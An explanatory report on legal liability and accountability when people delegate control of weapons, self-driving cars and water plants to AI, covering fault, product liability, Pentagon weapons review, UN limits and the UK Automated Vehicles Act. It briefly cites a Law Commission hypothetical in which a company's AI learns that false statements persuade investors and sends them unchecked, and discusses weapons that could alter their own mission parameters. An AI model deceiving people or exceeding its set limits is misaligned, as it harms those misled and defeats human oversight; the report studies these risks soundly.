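# Liability and accountability when humans delegate control of physical systems to AI

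## What it means to delegate control and remain answerable

People delegate control of a physical system when they let an automated system operate it without a person carrying out each action. Armed forces do this with air-defence batteries, drivers with motorway driving, and water companies with pumps and valves. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, points out that AI has no legal personality. When an automated system causes harm, therefore, nobody can sue or prosecute it, and a person, a company or a state has to answer instead.

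Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and to bear consequences for it. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. An officer who loses a command after a mistaken strike has been held at least partly accountable without being liable to anyone.

### A missile battery, a car and a water plant

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which intercept missiles from the ground, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. Breaking Defense reported that the batteries were in automatic mode when they shot down the Tornado, and fired on incoming threats unless a human overrode them. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, found that the Army had trained crews to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attack. But the batteries engaged only nine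 ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board also criticised the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war and had not been fixed.

The car case is hypothetical and based on a situation in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, a 2026 advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A car is driving itself along a motorway while the person behind the wheel reads. When roadworks appear, the system prompts the person rather late to take over. The person is slow to react, and the car hits a parked truck.

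In late 2021, the industrial computer that coordinated the Rosebery water treatment works in Scotland developed a fault. The inlet valves stayed open for about three and a half hours with no chemical dosing, according to DWQR, the Scottish drinking water regulator. Scottish Water, the utility, attributed the failure to an overloaded master controller with a faulty configuration, which overrode a second controller that should have closed the inlet. Samples taken afterwards met the standard. In August of that year, customers in Gorey, Ireland, fell ill after a power failure stopped a plant's chlorine pumps. The Irish Times' *Water treatment incident that left 46 people ill was prolonged* (2022) reported that an investigation found human error in detecting the problem had made the incident worse.

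Each case has several candidates for the blame.

| Who might answer | Patriot shootdowns | Car with a late takeover request | Rosebery water works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The crew, who could override a launch | The person behind the wheel | The employee on call |
| Operating organisation | The US Army | The fleet company, if the car belongs to one | Scottish Water |
| Manufacturer | Makers of the battery and of the identification equipment | The carmaker | The maker of the controllers |
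| Software supplier | Authors of the software that classified the aircraft | The supplier of the driving system | Whoever configured the master controller |
| State | The United States, for the conduct of its forces | The authority that allowed the car on the road | The public bodies that own and regulate the utility |

Even when many people could be held to account, there is no guarantee that any of them will be. Holland Michel (2024) argues in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* that the more people are involved in a use of force, the harder it may be to work out who is responsible. For example, an analyst's software might misread an image, a planner might rely on the result, and a commander might rely on the planner, though none of them could have spotted the original error. Organisations can also punish the wrong person, or punish the right one too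 lightly.

### Recommending, acting under supervision and acting alone

How much the machine does on its own affects which of these candidates is most likely. Some systems only recommend, and a person decides whether to act. Others act under a supervisor, who is assigned to watch and intervene. Still others act with nobody watching.

The usual scale for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the system both steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise throughout and be ready to take control with or without warning, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task while it is switched on, and the person becomes a "fallback-ready user", a term from the SAE table reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's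 *Level of Driving Automation*. This user may stop watching the road but must respond to a request to intervene, which SAE International's *Automated Driving* defines as a notification to begin or resume driving promptly. A Level 4 system needs no fallback user as long as it stays within its operating limits, meaning the places, times, conditions and tasks in which it may act. The big step is from Level 2 to Level 3, where the system takes over the job of watching the road.

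The American categories for weapons depend on who selects the target. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets with no further human action after someone activates it. Some autonomous weapons are also "operator-supervised", meaning they are designed so that a person can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates the semi-autonomous class with the popular phrase "human in the loop" and the operator-supervised class with "human on the loop". These definitions may change because the White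 House gave the Pentagon 90 days in 2026 to review and update them.

The two scales match only loosely. A Level 2 driver is in much the same position as the supervisor of an operator-supervised weapon, because both watch a machine that is already acting. A Level 4 car resembles an autonomous weapon without a supervisor. Level 3 has no real military equivalent. The nearest is a rule in the Pentagon directive that requires a weapon to break off or obtain further input from its human operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area.

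Systems that only advise fall outside both schemes. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes equipment that only warns a driver of hazards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn likewise distinguish software that recommends targets to commanders from weapon systems. These exclusions are reasonable for classification, but they can mislead anyone trying to assign responsibility. Holland Michel describes a drone that finds a target and drafts a plan of attack, leaving the human only to approve or refuse it. He argues that responsibility for such a joint decision may be harder to divide than responsibility for a person's decision to launch a fully autonomous weapon.

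The same hardware can operate under different levels of human control. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but Just Security found that in the field the operator reportedly makes the final decision on each target. Anyone judging responsibility therefore needs to know what the machine could do, which mode was running and what the rules of use required.

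### Four ways of being held to account

Compensation aims to restore injured people, as far as money can, to the position they were in before the injury. The Law Commission notes that product liability law places the cost partly on those best able to reduce the harm and insure against it. A claimant in England must show that their case is more likely than not to be true, a standard called the balance of probabilities.

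Criminal punishment condemns a wrong and deters others. It requires a higher standard of proof, beyond reasonable doubt, and, for most offences, a guilty state of mind such as intent or knowledge. That state of mind must be a human's, so to convict a company, a prosecutor generally has to attribute to it an individual's conduct and knowledge.

Regulatory sanctions enforce the conditions under which organisations may operate, and regulators can impose them even when nobody has been harmed. Since July 2026, Californian police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance directly to a manufacturer or operating company when its car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself. Greenberg Traurig adds that the state considers these notices when making decisions on permits, which may worry a company more than a fine would. Massachusetts penalised a water company after a valve malfunction let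 about eight gallons of undiluted potassium hydroxide into a pipe and a sensor failed to detect the result (WaterWorld, *Mass. penalizes Aquarion Water Company for drinking water violation*).

State responsibility is a state's duty to answer for breaches of international law by its organs, including its armed forces. Its purpose is to stop the breach and obtain reparation, and it can apply even when no one can identify the guilty individual. Schraagen's edited collection *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024) has one chapter on state liability for autonomous weapons and another on the liability of their programmers and designers.

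One event can trigger several forms of accountability at once, and none replaces the others. An insurer's payment to the truck's owner would not settle whether the person behind the wheel committed an offence or whether that model of car should stay on the road.

### The grounds of liability

Negligence is failure to take reasonable care, and it makes a party liable for the harm that results. A water company would be negligent if it knew that a controller kept failing, did nothing, and sent untreated water to its customers.

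Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. The owner of a reservoir that bursts may have to pay for the flooded houses downstream even if the reservoir passed every inspection.

Under product liability, a producer is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product, often even if it was not at fault. A carmaker, for example, would owe compensation for a crash caused by a faulty sensor. American claimants can also allege a defective design or a failure to warn, for instance about the conditions in which the system does not work. The European Union's revised rules expressly cover software sold on its own, according to the law firm Freshfields.

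Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, most often an employer for an employee. A haulage firm, for example, would pay for a crash its driver caused by carelessly using a Level 2 system on a road the system could not handle. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (final version 2026), a non-binding statement by a panel of lawyers and academics, reasons that the doctrine does not extend to AI, because an employer can be vicariously liable only for a legal person who is also liable, and an AI is not a legal person. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) points out that some duties are still non-delegable, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. Whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable when an AI causes the harm, even if they took care in deciding to use AI.

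If the person behind the wheel is hurt after ignoring a clear takeover request, a court could reduce their damages because they share the fault. English law calls this contributory negligence, and it cannot defeat the claim entirely. One of the taskforce's examples, in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, is a user who fails to intervene when errors first emerge.

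### Why AI makes fault and causation harder to prove

A claimant in negligence must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's breach, and that harm of that kind was reasonably foreseeable. This is often manageable with a conventional controller, because engineers wrote its rules and the same input gives the same output. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, and even its developers may be unable to explain a particular output. A claimant who cannot find out why a car swerved will struggle to show that more testing or better training data would have prevented it.

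The Law Commission considers a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The makers followed every standard, the robot had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests, and nobody can tell why it did so now. The makers' better defence is that they took every reasonable precaution and so breached no duty. Arguing that the injury was unforeseeable would be weaker, because English courts accept that even a very small risk can be foreseeable and do not require anyone to have foreseen the exact mechanism. If the makers succeed in showing that they breached no duty, the family cannot recover in negligence and would have to prove a defect under product liability law.

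Supply chains also make liability harder to assign. One firm may collect the data, another train the model, a third adapt it to a task and a fourth build it into a product, sometimes in different countries. The party closest to the victim may have had little influence over the design, while a data supplier with much more influence may never have dealt with the victim. It is often unclear which of them owed the victim a duty of care. Finding out usually takes expensive expert evidence, and the material an expert needs may be a trade secret.

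Delegating to AI can also make criminal liability hard to prove. In another of the Law Commission's examples, a company's AI learns that false statements persuade investors and sends them out without anyone reading them first. No employee knows that any particular statement is false, so knowledge is hard to prove. Recklessness requires proof that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably.

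The taskforce was less concerned about causation, concluding that the difficulties are no worse than those courts meet elsewhere. It thought a developer or deployer would very probably be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Where several parties in breach of duty each contributed to a single harm, it saw no reason in principle why a claimant could not succeed by showing that one party's breach made a material contribution. This is a persuasive account of the doctrine, though courts have decided few such cases. It is less helpful to a claimant who cannot afford expert evidence. The EU's revised rules offer such claimants more help by presuming a defect or causation in some cases unless the producer proves otherwise.

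Missing data, like learned behaviour, can make it hard to explain a failure. Scottish Water could say what went wrong at Rosebery, but the Defense Science Board often lacked the data to determine exact causes when it examined a missile system first fielded in the 1980s.

### The order of work

Much of what decides these cases is therefore settled before anything goes wrong. An organisation first decides which actions to hand over and within what operating limits. It names the individual who will supervise and the organisation that will be answerable, then checks that the supervisor has the time, information and means to intervene. That is doubtful when a missile crew has only seconds to act. Engineers separate the AI from controls it could damage and restrict who can see and use operational data. The organisation then needs records that show who or what was in control at each moment.

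Compensation and punishment depend on who remains answerable after control is delegated. After a car crash, injured people need to be compensated, and prosecutors have to decide whether any individual or company committed an offence. A single fault in a water or power system can affect thousands of customers. A mistaken or unlawful attack raises questions under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Some argue that autonomous weapons also create a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly or lawfully be held responsible for a harm.

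## Deciding what may be handed over, and within what limits

An organisation that delegates control has to decide what the system will do, who may approve that, and which limits the system cannot change on its own. At the Rosebery water works, for example, the untreated water would probably have stopped at the inlet if the master controller had been unable to override the valve closure.

A decision to delegate control to AI should name the function, because one product can perform several. "Using AI at the water works" might mean forecasting demand, recommending a chlorine dose or opening a valve. A bad forecast wastes money, while a wrongly opened valve can make a town ill, so a plant manager might reasonably approve forecasting without the board but ask the board to decide on valve control.

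### Legal review of new weapons

Armed forces have some of the most detailed written procedures for deciding what to delegate to AI and within what limits, and these start with a legal review. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires states that joined it to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol but carries out similar reviews as a matter of policy. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires lawyers to review every planned purchase or modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

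Some weapons are always unlawful, for example because nobody can aim them at a specific military target. With autonomous weapons, the harder question is usually where and how a force may use them. Just Security gives the example of Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy radar emitters by itself since the early 1990s. Such a weapon might be lawful over an empty desert but unlawful near a civilian airport if it could not tell the airport's radar from a military one. A lawyer can approve it only with limits on its use, and a later software change may undermine the approval.

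### The Pentagon's senior review

The directive also requires senior officials to review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before fielding (making it available for operational use).

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman |
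| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and human operators to exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and procedures allow this |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy interference | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor changes in the environment, data and use |
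| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

At the first review, officials also check the design against the directive's rule on finishing engagements within the intended time and area. The directive sets no maximum for either. A weapon that loiters for ten minutes and one that loiters for ten hours could both pass, as long as the design matches what commanders intend and accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target. The limits have to come from the programme and, later, from the commander's orders.

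Approval covers the weapon as the officials reviewed it. If its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, it needs both approvals again. A drone approved for attacking ships at sea would need new approvals before it could be given new software and used against vehicles in a city.

### Exemptions and the waiver

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review if they have no autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. A similar exemption covers the defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles. In these defensive roles, the weapon may target only equipment, not people. The last exemption is for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a radio beam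 that stalls an engine.

The directive did not exist in 2003, but the Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft that year would probably have qualified for its exemption for defending bases, because they targeted missiles and aircraft and their crews could override them. The exemption exists for a good reason, since a crew cannot deliberate over each missile in a salvo. But it also allows a type of weapon that has killed friendly aircrew to be fielded without the most senior check.

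Exempt weapons still need legal review, testing and training. Pentagon acquisition rules must also require staff to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Commanders may not use an exempt weapon outside its exempt role without specific approval. An investigator should therefore ask for the exemption document and compare it with what the weapon was doing.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver clause does not cover the separate requirement for a legal review.

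In a 2023 assessment of the directive, Human Rights Watch criticised the waiver and the lack of any outright ban, even on autonomous weapons that target people. It also cited a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. That could mean that the United States had built nothing that required it, or that the exemptions were very wide. When campaigners asked in 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the process, an official declined to discuss individual systems, so outsiders cannot tell from these statements how strict the review is.

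Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the review unless it forms part of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would close an important gap, because an error in such software can affect every weapon that relies on it.

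### The 2026 order and the defence bill

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, giving the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. The memorandum also requires a review every year afterwards. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, although it could have issued one without releasing it. The latest public version is from January 2023, so anyone examining a more recent approval would need to confirm which version applied.

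Congress may put some of these rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10 as part of the annual defence bill. The draft would write the existing review process into statute. It would require that human operators can supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon records its target selection data and logic. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

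The House committee's version tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but leaves most of the detail to officials. Congress was still debating the wider bill in early December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), so neither set of rules should be treated as law.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he was not especially worried about the revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress could make a difference by securing the human role in decisions to use force. A statute would be harder to undo than a directive, which the executive can rewrite alone. But enforcement would also need money. The Senate draft relies on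 the Pentagon's operational testing office, and Liang notes that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Limits in the UN experts' text

The most specific international list of limits comes from a group of government experts who meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The group agreed on a text in September 2026. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), sets out the main operational limits.

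Under that draft, states should restrict which types of target a weapon may attack, how long it may operate, what area it may cover and how many engagements it may undertake autonomously. People must be able to deactivate it in time, or it must be able to destroy or disable itself. The weapon should also be unable to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, even by learning during the mission.

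Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack mobile radar launchers within a ten-kilometre square, for half an hour, with no more than three strikes. The drone may choose which launcher to hit first, but it may not add nearby fuel trucks to its targets based on what it observes. The draft contains no figures, so each armed force has to set its own. The word "significantly" also leaves room for argument about how far a weapon may adjust its own instructions.

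Most of these limits are recommendations, worded as what states "should" do. But the draft prohibits the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. A state that set no time limit would not necessarily violate this prohibition, but it would struggle to show that it could anticipate the effects of a weapon left running for a month.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for IHL, wants stricter limits. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the July 2026 draft as a basis for treaty negotiations but proposed two additions, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also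 fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them.

The other addition would limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to normal service before the weapon strikes. Earlier versions of the experts' text included such a restriction, but the July draft did not.

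The restriction would be a military disadvantage, because a machine could not select a bridge that an enemy column was crossing, even where a commander could lawfully order its destruction. Short time limits would be less restrictive and would still reduce the bus problem, since people would have less time to change how they were using the bus. But the ICRC's rule is much easier to check afterwards. Investigators can usually establish whether a wreck was a tank, but it may be impossible to reconstruct how people were using a bus at a particular minute.

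### When a supplier sets the limits

A company that supplies AI can also set limits in its contracts. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions, including labelling the company a supply-chain risk.

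Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger troops and civilians. He also considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command already govern how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier should not add its own restrictions. A Pentagon official later told NOTUS that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use.

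The June memorandum made the Pentagon's view policy. The White House told agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

The concern about dependability is justified where a supplier could switch a system off during an operation. It is weaker when both parties agree on a restriction before deployment, because commanders would then know what the model is not allowed to do and could plan around it. Allowing "any lawful use" also does not settle Anthropic's point about reliability, because a use may be lawful and still be beyond what the model can do safely. The supplier often knows most about how its model fails.

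Contracts are nevertheless an unreliable way to limit weapons. A supplier may be unable to see how the military uses its model on a classified network, and the military can switch to a competitor. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that eight AI companies agreed in May to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. The government also has a weakness in these negotiations. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, describes the United States as a major customer for technology it cannot replicate or easily give up.

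If a military overrides a supplier's warning and the model then fails in the way the supplier described, the warning will be important evidence that officials knew of the risk when they approved the use.

### Where a car may drive itself

Vehicle engineers call a system's operating limits its operational design domain. SAE International's definition covers geography, time of day, weather, traffic and road features. The manufacturer defines the domain and designs the system to work within it, and in many places a regulator must approve the result.

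UN Regulation No. 157, which governs automated lane-keeping in many countries outside the United States, shows how specific the limits can be. It allows the system to drive only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. The first version capped the speed at 60 km/h, which regulators later raised to 130 km/h. When the car is about to leave its permitted conditions, it must prompt the person to take over, and it must stop safely if nobody responds. Because the regulation treats roadworks as something a manufacturer should expect, the carmaker in the hypothetical motorway crash would find it hard to excuse a late prompt by calling the roadworks a surprise.

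Other regulators attach the limits to a permit. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a self-driving feature for particular locations and circumstances. California has required companies that want to deploy self-driving cars to describe the operational design domain and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it. A company that wants to add motorways or fog must get approval for the change.

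Limits are much weaker when they exist only in the owner's manual. In 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that drivers could use Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not designed it. The board recommended that carmakers build in safeguards to confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Limits on location are easier to enforce than limits on weather, because a car can check its position against a map but has to judge from its sensors whether rain has become too heavy.

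### A generator and its thresholds

CISA, the American agency for cyber and infrastructure security, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight partner agencies. For infrastructure, the agencies recommend first asking whether an established technology would do the job, since AI adds complexity and new routes for attackers.

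In the example, a fictional company's industrial generator breaks down too often. The company considers using an AI system to predict likely failures 30 days ahead from sensor readings and maintenance records. The operations team would still schedule repairs and maintenance staff would carry them out, so the company would delegate only the prediction.

The company sets its conditions before recommending the system. Data collection must not push network use above 80% of bandwidth. The company must protect the data in storage and in transit, and log any access or change. False alarms must be rare, and each alarm must give staff enough context to act on it. To count as a success, the system must cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and raise overall equipment effectiveness (a standard measure of productive running time) by 10%.

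These thresholds address cost better than danger. The only risk in the company's assessment is that staff might replace equipment too early. Missing a failure could be worse, especially if managers cut routine inspections because they trusted the predictions. The example requires "reliable" detection but sets no maximum rate of missed failures, which a real company should add.

If the company later wanted the AI to shut down the generator by itself, it would have to decide whether to delegate that new function. CISA and its partners advise limiting AI's active control of physical equipment without a human in the loop, partly because AI may respond too slowly for some industrial processes. They also recommend failsafes that return control to conventional automation or to people. For example, the company could keep a simple protective relay that stops the generator when it spins too fast, and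 give the AI no way to change the relay's settings.

The agencies advise that large language models, which generate text from patterns in language, should almost certainly not make safety decisions for industrial equipment. The models can invent a plausible but false reading, and developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input may produce different responses. A safety system has to respond the same way every time pressure passes the limit. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but a model may still invent a reading. The agencies say language models are better suited to business networks, where they might help plan maintenance using data exported from the plant.

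### When the limits are vague

The central phrase in the Pentagon directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. Flexible wording is reasonable in a policy that covers both a ship's defensive gun and a swarm of drones. But the orders for each weapon then have to specify the level of judgment required, or nobody will be able to tell afterwards whether a commander complied.

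Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not explain when a scattered formation stops being the specific group that a person selected. If the swarm hunts down individual tanks and violates the law of armed conflict in doing so, the commander can reply that the order covered a formation, and the developers can reply that the drones attacked tanks in the area they were given. Both answers are plausible, so it becomes unclear whether the commander is responsible.

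More exact orders would make these defences easier to tell apart. The brigade could require the swarm to break off if the formation scattered or 30 minutes passed without a sighting, unless a named officer authorised a new search. If the drones carried on without that authorisation, investigators would look at the software and the people who tested it. An officer who authorised the search would have to explain why.

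The Senate's draft would help only partly. It lists tools for human control, such as a means of stopping the weapon, but NOTUS points out that the draft does not specify what human judgement would involve. An officer could have all of those tools and still approve a target after a two-second glance.

Civilian limits can fail in the same way. If a permit allows a car to drive itself in "light rain" and it crashes in a downpour that began a minute earlier, the manufacturer and the person behind the wheel can each argue that the other should have reacted. The generator company's requirement that false alarms be "rare" has a similar problem. Suppose staff ignore a correct warning after a month of false ones, and the generator breaks down. With a limit of, say, two false alarms a month, an investigator could tell from the log whether the supplier had delivered a poor system or the staff had ignored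 a good one.

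## Naming the person and the organisation that answer

Once an organisation has set operating limits, it must decide who answers if the system exceeds them or causes harm while staying within them. Under negligence law, courts decide this only after the harm. Newer rules assign duties to a role in advance, and a person or company must fill that role before the machine may operate.

Naming someone achieves little unless they know what the system is doing, can intervene, and have access to money or insurance to cover damages. A night-shift worker who has no way of stopping a shuttle is a poor choice to answer for its crashes, even if the job description assigns them that responsibility.

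### The company behind the driving

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines the most complete set of roles. Every vehicle authorised to drive itself in Great Britain must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times, most likely its manufacturer or software developer. The entity has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle able to drive itself safely and legally. It must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. A public register will name it, so someone hit by a self-driving car can look up who answers for the driving.

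The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on the detailed rules, explains that the entity needs enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life, respond to regulators and pay any penalties or redress. The department suggests that a company might prove it has this money with a bank balance, an overdraft facility or insurance. An overdraft seems the weakest of these, since a bank may withdraw it just when the company gets into trouble. Companies that run automated vehicles can also lose their parent company's funding. General Motors announced in 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise, its robotaxi company, about a year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

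If nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to drive, a licensed company, which the Act calls a "no-user-in-charge operator", must also oversee the journey. It has to detect and respond to problems, such as a breakdown on a tram line or a passenger who collapses. One company may hold both roles. The operator may hire a contractor to maintain vehicles or staff the control room, but the department expects the operator to keep ultimate legal responsibility.

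When a vehicle breaks a traffic rule, the government can fine the self-driving entity unless the operating company's failure to meet its licensing requirements wholly caused the breach. The entity can therefore still be fined in most cases where both contributed, such as when a remote assistant suggests a bad route around a parked van and the vehicle follows it into a cycle lane. The department holds that the automated system should keep final responsibility for the driving even when a remote assistant advises it.

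Anyone who uses a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it commits an offence unless an authorised feature is driving and a licensed company is overseeing the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. Users have a defence if they can show that they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that these conditions were not met.

### The person in the driving seat

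Some features still require a person in the car who can take over. While the feature is driving, that person is the "user-in-charge". The Department for Transport says they must be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat. They may watch the car's built-in screen, which switches off when they need to take over, but may not use a mobile phone.

The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, including speeding and dangerous driving. The immunity can continue after they take over. If the car hands back control a moment before an unavoidable collision, they are protected as long as they drove to the standard of a careful and competent driver.

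There are four exceptions. The user-in-charge can lose the immunity by:

- failing to take over by the end of the "transition period", the time the car allows after asking
- leaving the car where it is illegally parked
- not paying a toll or road charge
- tampering with the car so that it drives itself outside its authorised limits, or knowing that someone else has done so.

In the hypothetical motorway crash, the person reading behind the wheel would be immune if the car hit the truck during the transition period, but would normally lose that immunity once the period ended. The rules require the car to deal safely with a missed request, and the person could regain immunity if it had failed to do so. The UK Parliament set no minimum length for the period, although UN Regulation No. 157 sets one of ten seconds for lane-keeping systems.

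The person claiming immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the period had not ended. If they argue instead that the car mishandled the missed request, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the point, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Either argument would be hard to make without the car's data.

The user-in-charge also remains answerable for the car's condition. It is an offence to switch on self-driving when it would be obvious to a careful user that the car is in a dangerous state, for example because its tyres are bald.

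### Lying to the regulator

Regulators depend on companies to report how their vehicles perform. In October 2023, a driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says that Cruise lost its permit after claims that it had shown regulators a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging.

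In Britain, a self-driving entity or licensed operating company would commit an offence if it gave the government misleading safety information or withheld information it had to provide. The offence covers information that would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safe the vehicles are. The maximum sentence for an individual is five years. It rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. A company has a defence to the basic offence if it took all reasonable precautions.

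The Act also allows the government to require each company to nominate an individual, with their consent, to be responsible for this information. If the company commits the basic offence, so does the nominated individual, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions themselves. The company's precautions do not protect them. They appear to face the 14-year sentence too, because the more serious offence applies to anyone who has committed the basic one. Other senior managers are guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

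Nobody should accept the nomination without access to the engineers' raw incident reports, because a head of safety who sees only the marketing department's summaries would struggle to prove that they took reasonable precautions.

### Most of the British scheme is still to come

The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. A consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. In July, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, noted that the government had not yet responded to the evidence it had gathered on the detailed rules. *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, by the law firm CMS, puts full implementation in the second half of 2027.

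Permits for driverless taxi and bus services have been available since May 2026. But Popa (2026) reported in September, in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, that Wayve and Uber had launched their London service under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver. Until the government authorises vehicles under the Act, nobody can be a user-in-charge or claim the immunity.

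### Remote staff in Germany and California

Germany has had a comparable law since 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires a human technical supervisor for driverless vehicles, but the supervisor does not have to watch constantly. If a delivery van blocks the lane and the vehicle cannot pass without breaking a traffic rule, the vehicle stops, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to decide whether to approve it. The vehicle still must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, even if the supervisor has approved it, so an injury during an approved manoeuvre would raise questions about both the supervisor's decision and the software's check.

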